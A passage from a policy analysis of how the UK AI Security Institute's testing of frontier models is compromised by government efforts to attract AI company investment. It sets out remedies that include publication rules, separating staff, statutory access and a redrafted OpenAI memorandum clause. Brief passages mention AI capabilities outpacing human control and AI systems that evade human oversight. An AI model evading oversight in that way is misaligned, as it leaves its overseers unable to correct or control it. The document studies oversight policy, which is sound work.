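Publication would make linkage easier to prove or rule out, though it removes none of the premises. If a company offered a data centre one week and the institute dropped a test the next, somebody could at least ask why. Officials may also be more careful when they expect outsiders to read what they did. According to McDonald, they added the ban on partnerships between Matt Clifford's agency and Anthropic only after his job at Anthropic became public. The main drawback is the staff time publication would take, though some companies might also respond by putting less in writing.

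### Rules on publishing findings

A written rule could give the institute's director the final say on whether and when to publish, and limit how early ministers and companies see a report. Britain already has similar rules for official statistics, under which statisticians decide the content and timing of a release, and ministers who see it early usually do so no more than 24 hours ahead. An AI company would need longer, because it may have to fix a weakness before attackers read about it.

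For finished results, such a rule would remove most of the department's influence over the institute (premise 3). At present the decision can depend on the prime minister. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed their uncertainty. Burnham read this passage to MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors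 also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems.

The directors sent the letter even though its message was awkward for a government that wants people to use more AI. But Burnham asked them to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was launching a campaign for international rules on AI that day, and the letter helped his case. If it had been inconvenient, he could have kept it private.

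Companies can also limit what the public reads. In the same session, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A good rule would let a company ask for cuts but require the institute to disclose any it made.

The main drawback is that a company may hand over less if it cannot block a report. The rule also does not address tests that nobody ran.

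### Separate staff and recusal

The government could bar the officials who negotiate pilots and investment from meetings about test results. It could also require researchers with shares in a company, or a job offer from it, to leave the testing of its models to colleagues. These rules would deal well with personal conflicts of interest. They would also weaken premise 3 a little, since most pressure inside an organisation is informal and comes from people who see each other often.

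Keeping promotion and assessment apart has a drawback, because the team building an assistant on Claude needs to know about Claude's weaknesses. The institute could send that team written findings without letting it comment on drafts. Separation is also difficult because few people understand both frontier AI and how government works, and departments tend to give those people several jobs.

Jade Leung, for example, was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building the institute and for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK". For a time, she was working on the policy meant to bring OpenAI's data centres to Britain while holding a senior post at the body testing OpenAI's models. Nobody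 has suggested that she did anything improper, and somebody who knows both subjects can give better advice on each. She then took on a narrower combination of roles, as the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

Assigning promotion and assessment to different staff does not separate them for a minister who is responsible for both investment and the AI Security Institute. That minister would have to stand aside from decisions about one or the other.

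### Separate agreements

Putting research in its own document removes premise 4, the weakest part of the argument. This would take little more than some lawyers' time, and the institute's stand-alone agreements with Microsoft and Google DeepMind suggest companies will accept it. The institute's director could sign the document instead of a minister. It could also be a binding contract, which companies might accept for testing even if they wanted to keep talks about public services informal.

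Premises 2 and 3 would remain, because the same department would still want the investment and still control the institute.

### The break-up of DSIT

If the institute and the promoters belonged to different departments, the minister who wanted a company's investment would no longer control the institute's budget and remit. That ought to remove much of premise 3. Burnham's abolition of DSIT in July 2026 tested this remedy in practice, although he did not present it as a response to a conflict of interest. His government wanted to spread science and technology policy across departments.

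The Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, gave the first official account of what went where. In August Chi Onwurah complained that ministers had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). Ministers gave more detail in a September letter, which Koopman (2026) reported for City AM in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. Ball (2026) gives the location of the Incubator for AI in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*.

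| Responsibility | Where it went |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| AI adoption in the Civil Service | Cabinet Office |
| Overall AI strategy | Cabinet Office, with a new AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Government Digital Service (GDS) | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
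| Incubator for AI | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

Koopman places the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the new central office for Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office, so the two accounts agree. The institute's website footer still named DSIT as the parent department on 30 November, four months after the abolition.

The reorganisation separated the institute from two of the groups with most to gain from the companies. The officials who seek investment now work for the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. GDS, which is building the GOV.UK assistant with Anthropic, now belongs to the culture department. But the policy of getting civil servants to use AI moved with the institute, so their new department also has a reason to want the companies' products to succeed.

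The separation is even weaker at ministerial level, where one minister still holds both roles. Narayan serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Both departments issued his October speech (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*), and Onwurah addressed her September letter to him at both. He speaks publicly for the institute, while his other department is responsible for AI growth and investment.

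The overlap in Narayan's role may have grown. In February 2026 he told MPs that he was not responsible for putting AI into public services, but one of his two departments now leads on the Civil Service's adoption of AI. It is unclear how much of that work he oversees. Ball raised the same doubt about the AI brief as a whole.

The two roles are also combined at Cabinet level. Burnham announced in November that he would chair a Cabinet committee to pursue the opportunities of AI and manage its risks. This is reasonable, because somebody has to weigh growth against safety. It becomes a problem only if the committee can also influence what the institute reports.

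No minister appears to have said publicly who is now responsible for the four memoranda. Google DeepMind's runs until about December 2028 and covers work that falls under at least three departments. Presumably the Cabinet Office handles model access for the institute, the business department handles the automated laboratory, and the culture department handles engineering help for the Incubator for AI. Narayan is the obvious person to ask, since he answered questions about the memoranda before the break-up and works in two of the three departments. But nobody has clear responsibility for checking whether a company has met all its commitments under an agreement.

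The reorganisation took up a lot of time. A consultant told Ball in July that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October, and in the September letter ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned. Ball also notes that GDS had relied on the Cabinet Office's authority to push reluctant departments into modernising, and has now moved to a department with little political influence.

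Most departments now buy AI or hope to, and the Ministry of Justice, for example, has ChatGPT, so no reorganisation could place the institute in a department with no interest in AI companies.

### The Minerals Management Service

The United States separated promotion from safety in offshore drilling in 2010. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected the safety of their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded that April, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar split the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

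After the split, safety inspectors no longer worked for an agency that also earned money from drilling, but all three bodies still answered to the same secretary. A presidential commission wanted to protect the safety agency further by giving its director a fixed term. In 2016 the GAO found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and environmental oversight.

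The institute has almost the opposite problem. Its main strength is its technical staff, but it has no legal right to examine a model, whereas American inspectors always had a legal right to board a rig.

### A statutory body with a right of access

An Act of Parliament could give the institute independence and a legal right to examine models. Most of premise 3 would no longer hold if the institute were independent, with a fixed term for its director and a remit that ministers could not change without Parliament's approval. With a right of access, the institute would no longer need companies' consent, so a company could not punish it for a harsh report by withholding the next model.

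The institute would need both access to the models and independence from ministers. A minister could otherwise steer it away from awkward tests, even if it had access. Independence alone would let it publish freely, but it could not examine the models it was writing about.

By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill of this kind. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced a set of more modest measures:

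- wider use of frontier AI in the government's own cyber-defence, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible vulnerabilities;
- possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, to cover risks such as AI systems that evade human oversight;
- work on how to identify and report near misses;
- planning for serious incidents involving AI agents;
- support for checking developers' claims about how they have built and tested their systems.

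None of this would make the institute more independent. The government is extending the cyber-defence pilots, which may also increase its reliance on companies whose models the institute tests. The clause the government later tabled for the Bill could give it more leverage over critical suppliers, but the power would belong to ministers rather than to an independent institute.

Burnham's language on 30 November went further than his proposals for domestic law. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts would check how developers manage those risks. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. For now, the Prime Minister's Office described him as "offering"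 the institute's evaluations to companies, which can presumably refuse them. The Budget included £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber-defences and the protection of public services, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much the institute would get.

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and called for immediate action. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company's safety assessment differs from the government's. It recommended several kinds of legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

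Narayan (2026) told Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. The wait for a bill could be long, since the international talks will run through 2027.

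In his October speech, Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used the comparison to argue that laws achieve little unless the state has the expertise to enforce them. But the 1833 Act let inspectors enter a mill without the owner's permission, so his example supports giving the institute a right of access equally well.

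Such a right would have limits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most of the firms making the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch there late or not at all. The condition would also not cover models that a company uses only internally. If the US government forbade a company to share a model, the company could not obey both governments.

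Legal powers could also make companies less willing to give the institute what a law might not cover, such as non-public tools and engineers' time. If a bad report could delay a launch, it would harm the company far more than it does now. That would strengthen Premise 1 and give companies more reason to lobby the ministers who appoint the institute's director and propose its budget. A right of access without independence could make the conflict worse.

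### One clause redrafted

The government could adopt some of these remedies in its next memorandum. The institute clause in OpenAI's memorandum is a good one to rewrite because it is ambitious but vague. It says only that the two sides' work "may include expanding the existing partnership" through a programme for sharing technical information. The version below is still non-binding and, like the original, uses "will".

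> 1. OpenAI will give the AI Security Institute each new frontier model at least 30 days before release, including a version without misuse safeguards. It will also share its own test results. If another government asks it to withhold a model, OpenAI will tell the institute.

OpenAI could no longer share information instead of a model, and an outsider could check whether it met the deadline. The last sentence would not override a request like the White House's, but the institute would at least know why a model had not arrived.

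> 2. The institute will decide what to test, how to test it and what to conclude. Ministers and officials responsible for AI investment or adoption will take no part in these decisions.

The original does not distinguish the institute from the rest of the government. This wording addresses premise 3, including an unannounced decision not to run a test. Narayan would have to stay out of testing decisions while he worked on investment.

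> 3. The institute may publish its findings. It will send OpenAI a draft 21 days beforehand, and OpenAI may correct factual errors. OpenAI may also ask the institute to withhold, for up to 90 days, details that would help an attacker. The institute will disclose any such request.

This gives OpenAI time to respond but no veto. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, so OpenAI should be familiar with that period.

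> 4. OpenAI will not reduce the institute's access, its investment in Britain or its services to public bodies because of a finding. If it reduces the institute's access within a year of a critical report, it will publish its reasons. Departments may still reject a product because of the institute's findings.

The no-retaliation term covers only access, because a company has too many ordinary reasons to change an investment plan. Motives are hard to prove, particularly when a company can blame energy prices for cancelling a data centre, so the duty to publish reasons may matter more than the promise itself. The promise deliberately binds only the company, because there would be much less reason to test the models if departments had to ignore the findings when buying AI.

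> 5. This clause will last for 36 months, even if the government and OpenAI abandon their other plans.

The new term matches the length of Google DeepMind's memorandum and addresses premise 4 without a second document. OpenAI would still have to provide the institute with its next model even if it paused another data centre.

OpenAI might refuse to sign, particularly if its rivals had not accepted the same terms. If it signed and later backed out, the government could not sue, but MPs and journalists could point to the broken promise. They could hardly do that with a clause that only lists what cooperation "may include".
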